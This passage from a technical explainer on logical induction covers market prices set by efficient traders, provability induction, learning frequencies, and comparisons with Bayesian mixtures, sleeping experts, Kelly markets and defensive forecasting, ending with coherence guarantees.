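| 10–12 | 1/32 | 74.4 cents | 86 cents |
| 14–17 | 1/64 | 77.1 cents | 93 cents |

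On days 5, 9 and 13, when a copy places its last, reduced order, the price is slightly below the next level. The price continues to climb towards 80 cents.

The price rises because trader 3's orders disappear, not because trader 2 gets rich. Trader 2's winnings come entirely from trader 3, whose copies can lose at most 1/16 × 1 + 1/32 × 2 + 1/64 × 3 + ... = 1/4 of a weighted dollar in total. Trader 2's own weight is 1/4, so before weighting it can win at most one dollar in total, even if it is on the right side of every bet forever. Its orders also shrink, from a third of a share on day 1 to about 0.06 shares on day 17.

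A winner's orders grow with its wealth only if its strategy scales them that way. We could rewrite trader 2's formula as 2(1 + *w*)(0.8 − *p*), where *w* is its winnings so far in dollars. This would bring the price closer to 80 cents sooner. But *w* can't exceed one dollar, because that is all trader 3 can lose, so the change would at most double the size of trader 2's order at any given price.

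If only three in ten of the sentences were true, trader 3's valuation would be accurate and trader 2's copies would go broke instead. The price would fall to 55 cents when trader 2's one-dollar copy dropped out and to 46.7 cents when the two-dollar copy followed. This assumes that trader 3 loses no copies early on. A few true sentences at the start could eliminate its one-dollar copy, and the firm never readmits a copy that has dropped out, however good its strategy.

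In the original run every sentence is true, so 80 cents is still too low, and the market needs another trader to raise the price further. Suppose that trader 4, with weight 1/16, starts ordering 2(1 − *p*) shares of each new sentence when trader 3 has almost no weight left. The price rises to 84 cents, which is above trader 2's valuation, so trader 2 starts selling and loses 1.28 cents a day. Its earlier winnings against trader 3 delay the next rise, because they leave its one-dollar copy with nearly two dollars to lose, enough to last about 150 days. When that copy drops out, the price goes to 86.7 cents, then to 90 and 93.3 as more copies drop out.

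A trader with a tiny weight can still determine a price if no other trader bets against it. Suppose trader 40 is the only one trading some true sentence and orders 1 − *p* shares at price *p*. All its copies together have weight 2^(-40), so the firm gains 2^(-40) × (1 − *p*)² dollars. On day 40 the MarketMaker allows a gain of up to 2^(-40) dollars, so it could still set the price at zero. By day 45 it would have to set the price to at least 82 cents, and by day 50 to at least 96.9 cents.

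### Learning to expect theorems

In the example, a proof arrived every day. A pattern is more interesting when its instances take much longer to prove than to write down. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although the axioms can't prove this for all inputs at once. Running the program to the end on a particular input proves it for that input, but the running time grows very fast. Let φ_n be the sentence "on input *n*, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2". A different, fast program can write out these sentences one after another, even if nobody can finish running the original program on the later inputs.

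Their theorem, called provability induction, covers any such list. If an efficient program can generate the sentences φ_1, φ_2, φ_3, ... and each of them is provable, then

$$\text{price of } \varphi_n \text{ on day } n \;\longrightarrow\; 1 \quad\text{as } n \to \infty$$

If every sentence on the list is disprovable, the price goes to zero in the same way. The theorem holds however long the proofs take. Even if the proof of φ_n comes a trillion years later, the price of φ_n on day *n* still approaches a dollar as *n* grows.

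To prove this, suppose the price of φ_n on day *n* were below 95 cents for infinitely many *n*. A trader could wait for such a day, buy one share, hold it until the proof arrived, and then repeat. It would gain at least 5 cents each time and never risk more than a dollar, so it would exploit the market. The same argument works for 99 cents or any other threshold below a dollar.

The trader has to check whether its last bet has settled, but this check requires looking at what the deductive process has listed, which may take longer than an efficient trader is allowed. The paper's trader therefore runs the check for a limited number of steps each day and treats the bet as unsettled if the check hasn't finished. It may wait longer than necessary, but the money from every bet eventually becomes available again.

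A trader can wait a very long time for its shares to settle. In one of the paper's illustrations, the proofs of φ_1, φ_2 and φ_3 take 1, 10 and 100 days, and each later proof takes ten times as long as the one before. A share of φ_2 bought on day 2 settles around day 10. If the trader then buys φ_10, that share settles around day one billion. Garrabrant and colleagues note that they chose this trader to make the proof easy and that a cleverer one could profit faster. Still, the theorem gives no day by which the prices must be good.

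The list of traders contains every efficient program, so it includes one that generates these particular sentences and buys them whenever they are cheap, even if nobody has noticed the pattern. It also includes programs that sell these sentences and programs that buy sentences following some false pattern. As in the run of true sentences above, the outcomes of early instances affect the prices of later ones by determining which traders can still place orders.

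Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematicians Srinivasa Ramanujan and G. H. Hardy. Ramanujan produced formulas by unrigorous methods, and Hardy tried to prove them. Once he had proved enough of them, Hardy could reasonably trust a new formula before he had a proof. The sentence generator corresponds to Ramanujan, the output of the slow deductive process to Hardy's proofs, and the prices to Hardy's beliefs.

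Comparing the *n*th sentence with the *n*th day is arbitrary. If an efficient program can generate the whole list, one can also generate just the odd-numbered sentences or just the even-numbered ones. Applying the theorem to each half shows that the market eventually gives high prices to two new sentences a day, and similar arguments work for any polynomial rate. A companion theorem shows that, for large *n*, the price of φ_n stays near a dollar from day *n* onwards, even before φ_n is proved.

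The market can become almost certain of each new instance in time while remaining unsure of the general rule, "for every input, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2." That sentence has no proof from the axioms, and another of the paper's theorems shows that the price of any unprovable sentence stays below a dollar even in the limit.

### Learning frequencies

A trader can often tell from a pattern only how many sentences of some kind are true, not which ones. The paper's main example uses the digits of pi at positions given by the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that its value at (4, 4) has more digits than anyone could write down. The *n*th sentence is "the digit of pi in position Ack(*n*, *n*) is a 7." The sentence is short, but by *n* = 4 no computer could work out the digit. A sensible price is 10 cents, unless there is some way to predict these digits.

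Garrabrant and colleagues make "no way to predict" precise by considering efficient rules for picking infinitely many sentences from the list. A rule may use the market's prices, as long as it varies continuously with them, and it may pick a sentence partially, say with weight 0.3. The list is pseudorandom with frequency *p* if, under every such rule, the fraction of picked sentences that are true tends to *p*. They prove that the price of the *n*th sentence on day *n* then tends to *p*. For the digits of pi, the price tends to 10 cents if no such rule can do better than chance, which is plausible but unproven.

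The proof again uses a trader that would exploit the market if the prices were wrong. Suppose the price were 8 cents or less on infinitely many days. A trader could buy on those days, never holding more than one unsettled share at a time. Its purchases are a rule for picking out sentences, so by assumption about one in ten of its shares pays a dollar in the long run. A thousand shares would cost at most 80 dollars and pay about 100. If the price were too high infinitely often, another trader could profit by selling.

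This trader can lose money at first, because a long stretch without a 7 would mean a loss on every share. The definition of exploitation allows this as long as the losses have some limit. The paper formally derives provability induction as the special case in which every sentence is true and the frequency is 1.

The 10-cent price is temporary. When the deductive process settles a digit, the price of the sentence about that digit moves to a dollar or to zero, while newer sentences on the list are still near 10 cents. If there were a partial clue, the prices would have to reflect it. For example, the program from before might output 2 more often on inputs where some faster helper program outputs 17. If the prices didn't reflect this, a trader could profit by buying "the output is 2" only on those inputs.

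The theorem in this form doesn't cover some lists for which the right price seems obvious. In the paper's example, the sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The sentences in a block are all true if that block's assigned remote digit of pi is even, and all false if it is odd. Each sentence should be priced at 50 cents. But the latest block always makes up most of the list so far, so the fraction of true sentences never settles at one half, and the list isn't pseudorandom by the definition above.

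A bettor who buys every sentence in a block of a thousand is making a single bet a thousand times. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore prove a stronger theorem that considers only patient rules, which pick a limited number of sentences in the time it takes earlier picks to settle. The fraction of truths among the picked sentences can then converge to one half even when the blocks keep growing, in which case the price of each new sentence tends to 50 cents. The theorem also allows the right probability to change from day to day.

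### Can any logical inductor be seen as a market?

The paper's algorithm simulates a market, but its definition of a logical inductor requires only prices that efficient traders can't exploit. In *Markets are Universal for Logical Induction* (2019), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that such prices would still be market prices even if they were computed by a completely different method. For any logical inductor, he claims, there is a market that includes every efficient trader and has exactly the same prices. He compares this to decision theory, where it is more useful to know that every sensible way of choosing amounts to maximising expected utility than to know only that maximising it is sensible.

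The construction starts with a single trader, *T*, and a sequence of prices that *T* can't exploit. A second trader, *M*, represents the rest of the market and takes the other side of all of *T*'s orders. When *T* buys three shares, *M* sells three, so the market balances at the given prices.

As Wentworth points out, this seems to prove too much, because it works just as well for prices that *T* can exploit. But *M* can trade forever on a finite budget only if *T* can't exploit the prices. If *T* buys one share a day in the market that prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents forever, *M* has to sell that share, and it loses another 50 cents each day in the worlds where 1+1=2 is true. With a budget of 1,000 dollars, *M* runs out of money on day 2,000, and a larger budget only postpones this. If *T* can't exploit the prices, its gains have an upper limit. *M*'s losses equal *T*'s gains, so they have the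 same limit, and some finite budget is enough to cover them.

To cover a whole logical inductor, *M* trades against all efficient traders at once, each with its own budget. Wentworth says that this works even for infinitely many traders if their total budget is finite. The post's argument is incomplete because a finite total budget limits what the traders can lose, while *M* needs a limit on what they can gain, and infinitely many finite gains can add up to an infinite one. We can repair the argument by giving each trader a weight small enough to offset its largest possible gain. We can choose these weights after seeing the prices because the result claims only that some suitable market exists. The paper's own prices don't need this repair because the firm never gains more than a dollar, which *M* can cover with a budget of one dollar.

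The construction shows that a market could have the given prices, but not that trading would lead to them. *M* doesn't have to be efficient, and we design it already knowing the prices. In the post, *M* orders the exact opposite of the other traders at every price, so the market would balance at a bad price just as well. Wentworth cautions that simulating a market may not be the only way to implement a logical inductor. The result does establish that efficient traders can't exploit the prices if and only if someone with finite money could take the other side of their bets forever.

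He expects similar arguments to work outside logic. He thinks several conditions that usually lead to a single utility function lead to a market instead when we relax the assumptions, so he suggests modelling some agents as markets of subagents.

One reader objected in the comments that the two kinds of market seem different, because in the paper one big trader faces a MarketMaker, apparently with no trader on the other side. This is correct, since the MarketMaker can leave the big trader buying at a dollar or selling at zero with nobody on the other side. The same reader then suggested that an efficient trader's opposite could take the other side, since it is also an efficient trader and so is already in the market.

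In the paper's algorithm, a trader and its opposite would not cancel exactly, because they stand at different places in the list and so have different weights. This is useful, because orders that always added up to zero would leave the price undetermined. Even if the two started with equal weights, their orders would soon stop cancelling, because the budget limits would remove copies of the losing trader one by one.

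## How does this differ from other ways of combining forecasters?

Most methods of combining forecasters average their probabilities, giving more weight to forecasters with a better record. A trader in a logical inductor submits an order instead, and doesn't need to assign a probability to anything.

### The Bayesian mixture

A Bayesian mixture starts from a set of hypotheses, each of which assigns a probability to everything that could happen. Hypothesis *i* has a weight *w*ᵢ, and the weights add up to 1. If the hypothesis gives the next sentence probability *p*ᵢ, the mixture's forecast *p*, and the hypothesis's new weight once the sentence turns out true, are

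$$p = \sum_i w_i\,p_i, \qquad w_i^{\text{new}} = w_i\cdot\frac{p_i}{p}$$

If the sentence turns out false, 1 − *p*ᵢ replaces *p*ᵢ and 1 − *p* replaces *p*. A hypothesis gains weight whenever it gave the actual outcome a higher probability than the mixture did.

Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of induction mixes hypotheses for every computable sequence of observations and gives simpler ones more weight. The mixture predicts as well as any computable predictor, up to a constant amount of error, but no program can compute it. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as a Solomonoff-style approach to logical uncertainty.

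The trouble with such mixtures is that every hypothesis has to predict everything. Suppose one sentence comes up each day and we learn by evening whether it is true. The sentence on each even-numbered day always has the same truth value as the one the day before. Hypothesis A contains this rule but nothing useful about odd days. Hypothesis B predicts the odd days perfectly but contains nothing useful about even days. Each has to fill in the other days somehow, and does so with 50%. If the two start with equal weights, they and their mixture give the right answer these probabilities:

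| | Odd days | Even days |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A | 50% | 100% |
| Hypothesis B | 100% | 50% |
| Mixture | 75% | 67% |

After each odd day, B has twice the weight of A, and after the following even day their weights are equal again. This cycle repeats forever, so the mixture never gives the right answer a probability above 75% on odd days or 67% on even days, although one of the two forecasters always gives the right answer.

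A third hypothesis that combined A's rule with B's would fix this, and Solomonoff's mixture contains one. But covering every combination of twenty separate regularities would require about a million hypotheses. *Isoelastic Agents and Wealth Updates in Machine Learning Markets* (Storkey, Millin and Geras, 2012) makes the related point that Bayesian averaging suits cases where one of the competing models is correct, while in many real problems the best available model is a combination.

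### Experts who may abstain

Computer scientists study a similar problem under the name of prediction with expert advice. They don't assume that any expert is right, or even that the outcomes follow a probability distribution. The aim is to do almost as well as the best expert, whatever happens. A common rule multiplies each expert's weight by a factor that shrinks with its latest loss ℓᵢ, and then rescales the weights to add up to 1:

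$$w_i^{\text{new}} = \frac{w_i\,e^{-\eta\,\ell_i}}{\sum_j w_j\,e^{-\eta\,\ell_j}}$$

The number η sets how fast the weights react. One standard measure of loss is log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the expert gave to the actual outcome. It is 0 if that probability was 100%, 0.69 if it was 50%, and 2.3 if it was 10%. With log loss and η = 1, this rule is the same as the Bayesian one.

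Experts can also be allowed to abstain, in what learning theorists call the "sleeping experts" setting. The forecast is then an average over the experts who are awake:

$$p = \frac{\sum_{i\ \text{awake}} w_i\,p_i}{\sum_{i\ \text{awake}} w_i}$$

The awake experts then gain or lose weight by the Bayesian rule, while the sleeping experts keep theirs. If expert A sleeps on odd days, expert B sleeps on even days, and each is right when awake, the combined forecast is right every day from the start. The guarantee now compares the forecast with each expert only over the rounds in which that expert was awake.

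### Bettors who stake a share of their wealth

Garrabrant and colleagues say that their use of market prices as beliefs closely resembles a market that Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock analysed in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (2012). Everyone in that market follows the Kelly criterion, a betting rule that maximises the long-run growth of wealth. A bettor with belief *p*ᵢ stakes the fraction (*p*ᵢ − *p*)/(1 − *p*) of her wealth on the event if the price *p* is lower than her belief, and the fraction (*p* − *p*ᵢ)/*p* against it if the price is higher.

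Let *w*ᵢ now be bettor *i*'s share of the money in the market. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that supply and demand balance when the price is the wealth-weighted average of the bettors' beliefs, and that bettor *i*'s share after the event occurs is *w*ᵢ*p*ᵢ/*p*. These are the two formulas of the Bayesian mixture, with wealth in place of the weights. The bettors never revise their beliefs, but the market updates by Bayes' rule because money moves to those who were more accurate.

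In the earlier run of true sentences, trader 2 valued each sentence at 80 cents, trader 3 valued it at 30, and trader 2 had twice the weight. Two Kelly bettors with these beliefs, holding two thirds and one third of the money, also start at a price of 63.3 cents. The first stakes 45% of her wealth and the second stakes 53% of his. After one true sentence they hold 84% and 16% of the money, so the next price is 72.1 cents, and on day 5 it is 79.5. The logical inductor's price was still 63.3 cents on day 4 and had only reached 77.1 by day 14. The Kelly market moves faster because its bettors scale their stakes with their wealth, whereas traders 2 and 3 used the same formula however much they had won or lost.

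Beygelzimer and colleagues also simulated a market of 100 Kelly bettors with equal starting wealth and randomly chosen beliefs, who bet 150 times on an event with a true probability of one half. The price followed the observed frequency of the event very closely. After 15 rounds of one run, the event had occurred 10 times, and the bettors with beliefs near two thirds were the richest. The distribution of wealth matched the one Bayes' rule gives for 10 successes in 15 trials.

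Cautious gamblers often stake only a fraction λ of what the Kelly criterion recommends. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that this is equivalent to full Kelly betting with a belief partway between one's own and the market's, λ*p*ᵢ + (1 − λ)*p*. The price becomes

$$p = \frac{\sum_i \lambda_i\,w_i\,p_i}{\sum_i \lambda_i\,w_i}$$

A bettor with λ = 0 accepts the market price and doesn't bet. If every bettor's λ is either 0 or 1, the formula is exactly the one for sleeping experts, so a Kelly market can handle bettors who don't bet in some rounds.

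The market's performance comes with a bound. Let *L* be the total log loss of the prices after any number of rounds, and *L*ᵢ that of one bettor's beliefs. Then

$$L \;\le\; L_i + \ln\frac{1}{w_i}$$

where *w*ᵢ is the bettor's starting share. If 100 bettors start out equal, the market's total loss is never more than ln 100, or about 4.6, above that of the best of them. That is roughly the cost of seven forecasts of 50%, spread over the market's entire history. The proof takes two steps. Each round multiplies a bettor's share by the probability she gave to the outcome, divided by the probability the price gave to it, so after many rounds her share is *w*ᵢ times *e* to the power *L* − *L*ᵢ. No share can exceed 1, because the total amount of money is fixed, and the bound follows. It holds even if an adversary picks the outcomes.

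### Bettors with other attitudes to risk

Kelly bettors maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth. Storkey and colleagues worked out how markets set prices when bettors have other attitudes to risk. If all bettors have exponential utility, meaning that their willingness to risk a given sum doesn't depend on how rich they are, the price is a geometric average of their beliefs, rescaled so that the probabilities add to 1. Suppose one bettor thinks an event is 99% likely and another thinks it is 50% likely. Two equally rich Kelly bettors would set the price at 74.5 cents, while two exponential bettors would set it at about 91 cents. The formula for exponential bettors doesn't include their wealth, so a bettor with a good record gains no influence over the price.

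A wider family, the isoelastic bettors, stake amounts proportional to their wealth but differ in how much they dislike risk, which a number η measures (a different η from the one above). If all of them have the same η, the price of outcome *k* is

$$c_k = \Bigl[\sum_i V_i\,P_i(k)^{1/\eta}\Bigr]^{\eta}$$

Here *P*ᵢ(*k*) is bettor *i*'s probability for outcome *k*, and *V*ᵢ depends on the bettor's wealth and on how well its beliefs agree with the others'. Setting η = 1 gives the Kelly market again. Higher values of η put more emphasis on outcomes the bettors agree about.

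Storkey and colleagues tested such markets on seven standard classification problems. In one set of tests, each bettor was one of the 20 decision trees in a random forest, a method that averages the predictions of many trees. On all seven problems, a market of isoelastic bettors with varied attitudes to risk gave the right answers higher probabilities than the forest's average did. It also generally beat a market of Kelly bettors. On the problem of recognising letters, the change in attitude to risk helped more than letting wealth shift between bettors, probably because the trees were already about equally good. Every bettor in these experiments predicted every case, so they didn't test how well a market combines specialists.

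These results depend on everyone in the market following a known betting rule. Beygelzimer and colleagues note that nothing general can be said about a market without Kelly bettors. If one person bets by the Kelly criterion and the others forecast better but bet less rationally, the Kelly bettor may end up with the money, which can make the prices worse. Logical induction doesn't assume any particular betting rule. Its traders include some that bet like Kelly bettors and some that bet absurdly, and it relies on budgets to limit the damage from the absurd ones.

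### Models of part of the world

Someone who knows only A's rule about even days has no reason to forecast 50% for the other days. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) represents this kind of partial knowledge as an incomplete model, and uses essentially the same example, in which observations come in matching pairs. An incomplete model is a convex set of probability distributions, so any mixture of two members is also a member. The model for A's rule contains every distribution in which the second observation of each pair copies the first, however the first observations are distributed.

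Kosoy proves that for any countable collection of such models, there is a forecasting method whose forecasts converge, with probability 1, to every model in the collection that contains the true distribution, even when several do. The stalemate between A and B shows that an ordinary Bayesian mixture lacks this guarantee for partial rules.

The method generalises logical induction from mathematical sentences to streams of observations. Kosoy calls the traders gamblers, and gives each incomplete model a set of gamblers who bet whenever the forecast lies outside the model. Suppose each observation is 0, 1 or 2, and comes through a faulty sensor that reports a random value 30% of the time. Each value has a probability of at least 10%, whatever the sensor is measuring. If the forecast gives the value 0 only 5%, a gambler can pay 5 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the value is 0, which is worth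 at least 10 cents on average under every distribution in the model. Because the model is a convex set of distributions, such a bet exists for any forecast outside it. The method uses a fixed-point argument to find forecasts at which the gamblers as a group make no profit.

As Kosoy points out, the sleeping-experts setting already covers the paired observations if we only want to predict the next one. Incomplete models can also constrain a single observation without fully determining it, for example by requiring the next number to be odd. Scientific laws are often partial in this way. A comment on the post *towards a formal scientific epistemology* gives the example of conservation of energy, which doesn't determine the half-life of tritium.

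A trader in a logical inductor can profit from A's rule without predicting the even days. Suppose φ is the sentence for day 1, ψ is the sentence for day 2, and neither has been settled yet. The market prices φ at 70 cents and ψ at 40. Like the double-negation trader, this one sells a share of the more expensive sentence and buys a share of the cheaper one. Once the deductive process has listed that φ and ψ are equivalent, the trader is 30 cents ahead in every plausible world. An expert with the same knowledge could copy the price of φ and announce 70% for ψ, but if both sentences were false, it would lose weight for the error it copied.

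Traders of this kind have one disadvantage compared with Bayesian hypotheses. A Bayesian can credit a new hypothesis for how well it would have predicted all the data so far. Garrabrant and colleagues mention the orbit of Mercury, which astronomers had long known to deviate from Newton's predictions when Einstein's theory explained the deviation. A new trader can't earn anything from such old evidence, because the price of a known fact is already close to a dollar. Its starting weight reflects only its place in the list. We can't easily score it on the past either, because its orders would have changed the prices it was responding to.

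### Defensive forecasting

Defensive forecasting is the method closest to how a logical inductor sets its prices. The forecaster picks a probability that a continuous betting strategy can't profit from. Kosoy describes it as earlier work with similar ideas in a somewhat simpler setting. *Predictions as statements and decisions* traces it to a lemma by Levin about tests of randomness, and credits Akimichi Takemura with the first version for betting games, in 2004.

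In *Defensive forecasting*, Takemura, Vovk and Shafer use betting strategies to turn laws of probability into forecasting algorithms. They start with a strategy for the bettor, Skeptic, that would make him rich if the forecasts and outcomes violated some law, such as the law of large numbers. A forecaster who keeps Skeptic from getting richer produces forecasts that obey the law, whatever the outcomes are.

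The quality of the forecasts depends on how demanding the law is. Suppose Skeptic only checks that the forecasts match the outcomes on average. Forecaster can then announce 1 whenever the event has happened more times than the sum of the past forecasts, and 0 whenever it has happened fewer times. The two totals never differ by more than 1, but every forecast is a claim of certainty, and for a fair coin about half of them are wrong.

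A better test requires calibration, which means that the event should happen on about 30% of the occasions when the forecast is near 30%, and likewise for other values. The authors simplify the resulting algorithm to a rule that picks a forecast *p* satisfying

$$\sum_{i<n} e^{-(p-p_i)^2/4\sigma^2}\,(y_i-p_i) = 0$$

where *p*ᵢ is an earlier forecast and *y*ᵢ is 1 if the event happened that time and 0 if it didn't. The exponential factor gives most weight to earlier forecasts close to *p*, and σ sets how close they have to be. The rule therefore looks for a value at which past forecasts have been neither too high nor too low. If there is no such value, the forecast is 1 or 0, by the rule described earlier.

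In a test on 1,000 random bits, the rule's forecasts were almost identical to those of a standard method based on the frequency so far. The test then continued with 1,000 zeros followed by 1,000 ones. The forecasts fell fairly quickly once the zeros began, and rose again once the ones began, but lingered near 50% on the way up. The rule found each forecast in only ten steps, halving the range left to search each time, whereas the MarketMaker in logical induction has to try one list of fractions after another.

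Defensive forecasting also runs into the same paradox as the sentence "my price today is below 50 cents". The statistician Philip Dawid described a sequence in which the event happens exactly when its forecast is below 50%, so no forecaster can be strictly calibrated on it. Defensive forecasts for this sequence converge to 50%, and a continuous test can't detect the failure. If Skeptic's bets can jump, Forecaster has to choose forecasts at random. *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (Vovk, 2007) derives this random version from the continuous one by smoothing out the jumps in the bets.

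In *Defensive forecasting*, the forecaster considers only one event at a time and learns each outcome before making the next forecast. In exchange, the guarantee is stronger than the logical inductor's in one respect, because Skeptic's capital never grows in any round, whereas the MarketMaker allows the TradingFirm a small gain every day. *Defensive forecasting for optimal prediction with expert advice* (2007) applies the method to experts, whose advice may depend continuously on the forecast, much as a trader's order depends on the price.

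### Slow settlement and weaker bounds

A logical inductor prices every sentence of a formal language and takes account of every efficient trader. The more fundamental difference is that expert advice, Kelly markets and defensive forecasting all assume each round ends with a known result, while a logical inductor has to price sentences whose proofs may take a trillion years or may not exist. If the axioms leave a sentence undecided, we can't calculate the log loss of a forecast. A Kelly market has a similar problem, because a bettor with unsettled bets has a different amount of wealth in each plausible world, and it isn't clear which amount should determine her influence. The logical inductor uses plausible worlds and budgets to avoid both problems, but they weaken its guarantees about errors.

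Logical induction's guarantee is much weaker than the bound for Kelly markets. If a bettor in a Kelly market starts with 1/2^21 of the money and is correctly certain of every sentence in a long series, her log loss is zero, so the market's total log loss on the series can't exceed ln(2^21), or about 14.6. Each true sentence priced at 95 cents adds about 0.051 to that loss, so the market can price these sentences at 95 cents or less at most 283 times. Trader 20's one-dollar copy has the same starting weight in a logical inductor, but as we saw, it could earn 5 cents a day for about 126 million days before reaching its ceiling.

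Much of this gap comes from the trader's fixed stakes. A trader at the same place in the list could reinvest its winnings and always stake half of its money. At a price of 95 cents, its money would grow by 2.6% a day and reach the same ceiling after about 600 days, assuming each proof arrives before the next trade. In the earlier example where each proof takes ten times as long as the last, the trader's second bet settled only around day one billion. Its third would take 10 to the power of roughly a billion days to settle, and it would need about 600 bets. No design can fully fix this, since Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no computable function can compute, for every provable sentence, how long a logical inductor's price will take to get close to a dollar.

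## What coherence does the market guarantee, and when?

A logical inductor becomes fully coherent only in the limit of unbounded time, where the prices of all sentences converge to values that together form a probability distribution. Before that, errors shrink along any series of sentences that an efficient program can generate, but nobody can say in general how quickly. The definition allows arbitrarily bad prices on any single day.

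### Why prices settle

Every price in a logical inductor approaches a limit, even if the axioms never prove or disprove the sentence being priced. If a price never settled, it would keep falling below one level and rising above a higher one, say 40 and 60 cents. The trader described earlier, which buys one share when the price is low and sells it when the price is high, would profit from every swing while risking less than a dollar. It would therefore exploit the market, but no efficient trader can exploit a logical inductor.

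This trader only reacts to the current price, so it doesn't need to predict the swings. Its program must contain the right two levels, which nobody could know in advance. But there is an efficient trader for every pair of levels, so some trader uses a pair that works.

### Why the final prices are coherent

The logician Haim Gaifman showed in 1964 that numbers attached to sentences form a coherent probability distribution if they meet these conditions:

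- Every provable sentence has probability 1.
- Every disprovable sentence has probability 0.
- If the axioms prove that A and B can't both be true, the probability of "A or B" is the sum of the other two.

Garrabrant and colleagues show that a trader could exploit a market whose final prices violated any of these coherence conditions. For example, if a proven sentence stayed at 97 cents, a trader could buy a share every day and gain 3 cents each time without risk.

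For the last condition, suppose A costs 30 cents, B costs 40, and "A or B" costs only 60. The trader waits until the deductive process has listed that A and B exclude each other. It then buys a share of "A or B" for 60 cents and sells a share each of A and B for 70 cents in total. If one of the two is true, the share it bought is worth a dollar, which covers the dollar it owes. If neither is true, all three shares are worthless. The trader therefore keeps 10 cents in every plausible world, and it can repeat the trade the next day. If "A or B" cost more than A and B together, it would make the opposite trades.

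The market's final prices form a probability distribution over all the complete and consistent ways of extending the axioms. They respect logical relations even between sentences that the axioms leave undecided. For instance, if A provably implies B, the final price of B is at least that of A.

Coherence in the limit is a fairly weak requirement by itself. A reasoner could price "the program outputs 0" and "the program outputs 1" at a dollar each until it had run the program, and still meet it. An earlier algorithm that Abram Demski published in 2012 is also coherent in the limit.

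We also can't skip ahead to the final prices, because no program can compute them. If one could, we could use it to go through all sentences one by one and add either the sentence or its negation to the axioms, always keeping the probability of the whole collection above zero. That would give a complete and consistent extension of arithmetic, and Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out any program that produces one.

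*No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* points out that a market would be exploitable even if it posted its final prices every day from the start. For an infinite string of bits that the axioms leave open, there are 1,024 sentences that each state a possible version of the first ten bits. Exactly one of them is true, so their prices add up to a dollar and at least one costs no more than a tenth of a cent. A trader can go through all sentences of this kind, for longer and longer beginnings of the string, buying a dollar's worth of one sentence each day and selling the shares back the next day at the same price. It never risks more than a dollar. But on the day it holds the cheap ten-bit sentence, it has over a thousand shares, each worth a dollar in the worlds where the sentence is true. For longer beginnings, the number of shares grows without limit, so the trader exploits the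 constant prices.

The post takes this as a sign that the criterion is too strict, since it seems to restrict how traders behave on the way to the limit rather than the limit itself. It proposes ignoring gains that occur only in a set of worlds with probability zero, or requiring that a trader's wealth in some world tend to infinity instead of spiking now and then. A reply sketches a trader that would exploit constant prices even under the second proposal. The trader buys ever longer conjunctions, spending 50 cents, then 25, then 12.5 and so on, and the conjunctions' prices have to fall at least as fast as its spending. If one is too expensive, the trader sells it along with the longer ones, gets its money back and tries a different sentence. It eventually settles on a sequence of conjunctions whose shares are worth unlimited money in any world where all of them are true.

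### Consistency along a series of sentences

The more useful guarantees concern series of related sentences. For example, a program might always output 0, 1 or 2 but run very slowly. Each input *n* has three sentences, one for each possible output, and the axioms prove that exactly one is true. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that their prices on day *n* add up to nearly a dollar when *n* is large. If the sentences cost 50, 40 and 30 cents, a trader could sell one share of each for $1.20 and owe exactly a dollar in every world that remains plausible once the deductive process has caught up. If errors of this size kept recurring, the trader would exploit the market.

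The same holds for any linear relation between sentences that an efficient program can write out. Suppose the sentences come in groups of seven, and exactly three in each group are true. The prices in each group will come to add up to about three dollars, even if they don't yet indicate which three sentences are true. When one price in a group changes after that, others have to change to keep the total near three dollars. Similarly, if an error in some helper program always means that the main program outputs 0, the price of "the output is 0" will not stay noticeably below the price of "the helper reports an error". Prices can satisfy these relations long before they are accurate.

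"Nearly" and "about" here mean that for every tolerance, however small, there is some day *N* after which the error for the *n*th group on day *n* stays within it. The theorem gives no upper bound on *N*.

Prices also have to agree with the facts on average. Among the sentences in a series that cost about 80 cents on their day, the fraction that are true settles at about 80%, if it settles at all. It may not settle, as in the earlier example of growing blocks of sentences that are all true or all false. A reasoner who sensibly prices every sentence there at 50 cents may find that the last billion were all true, and later that the last trillion were all false. In such cases the theorem guarantees only that the market's average error keeps returning to nearly zero.

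A stronger result applies if we check the market only on occasions spaced far enough apart for an efficient program to determine whether each sentence is true before the next one is due. The average error then converges to zero, so no efficient method of picking such occasions can reveal a lasting bias in the prices.

### Any finite stretch can be wrong

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one if we change its prices in any way on finitely many days. Their example is a market that prices every sentence at zero on day 23. A logical inductor could also price both a sentence and its negation at 90% for the first million days.

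A trader that sold a share of each on all of those days would end up 800,000 dollars ahead in every plausible world, but a finite profit doesn't count as exploitation.

No other trader could exploit the altered prices either. If one did, we could write a second trader with the two million altered prices stored in its program. It would place no orders for the first million days, then copy the first trader, using the stored prices wherever the first trader would look up an altered one. It would miss only the first trader's early orders, which can change its net worth by a limited amount. So it would exploit the original market, which is impossible.

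The paper's algorithm does somewhat better than the definition requires, because it limits what each trader can earn from the first day on, but that limit is very high for traders far down the list.

Early market prices can imply conditional probabilities above 100%. The probability of φ given ψ is the price of "φ and ψ" divided by the price of ψ. If prices don't yet reflect that "φ and ψ" can't be more likely than ψ, the market might price "φ and ψ" at 12 cents and ψ at 1 cent, which gives a conditional probability of 1,200%. *Logical Induction* therefore caps conditional probabilities at 100%. The capped prices still form a logical inductor for the original axioms plus ψ, because the definition allows early errors that the market later corrects.

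### No computable limit on the wait

No computable function gives, for every theorem, a day by which its price has become reliable. The proof uses self-referential sentences. Suppose *f* were a computable function such that, if φ is provable, its price stays above 95 cents from day *f*(φ) onward. For unprovable sentences, *f* may return any number.

Now consider a series of sentences that refer to their own prices. The *n*th sentence, σ_n, is

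$$\text{“On day } \max(n, f(\sigma_n)) \text{, my price is at most 95 cents.”}$$

Since *f* and the prices are computable, a long enough calculation proves or disproves each of these sentences. If σ_n were true, it would be provable, and *f* would guarantee a price above 95 cents on the day in question, which would make σ_n false. So every σ_n is false, and its price that day is above 95 cents.

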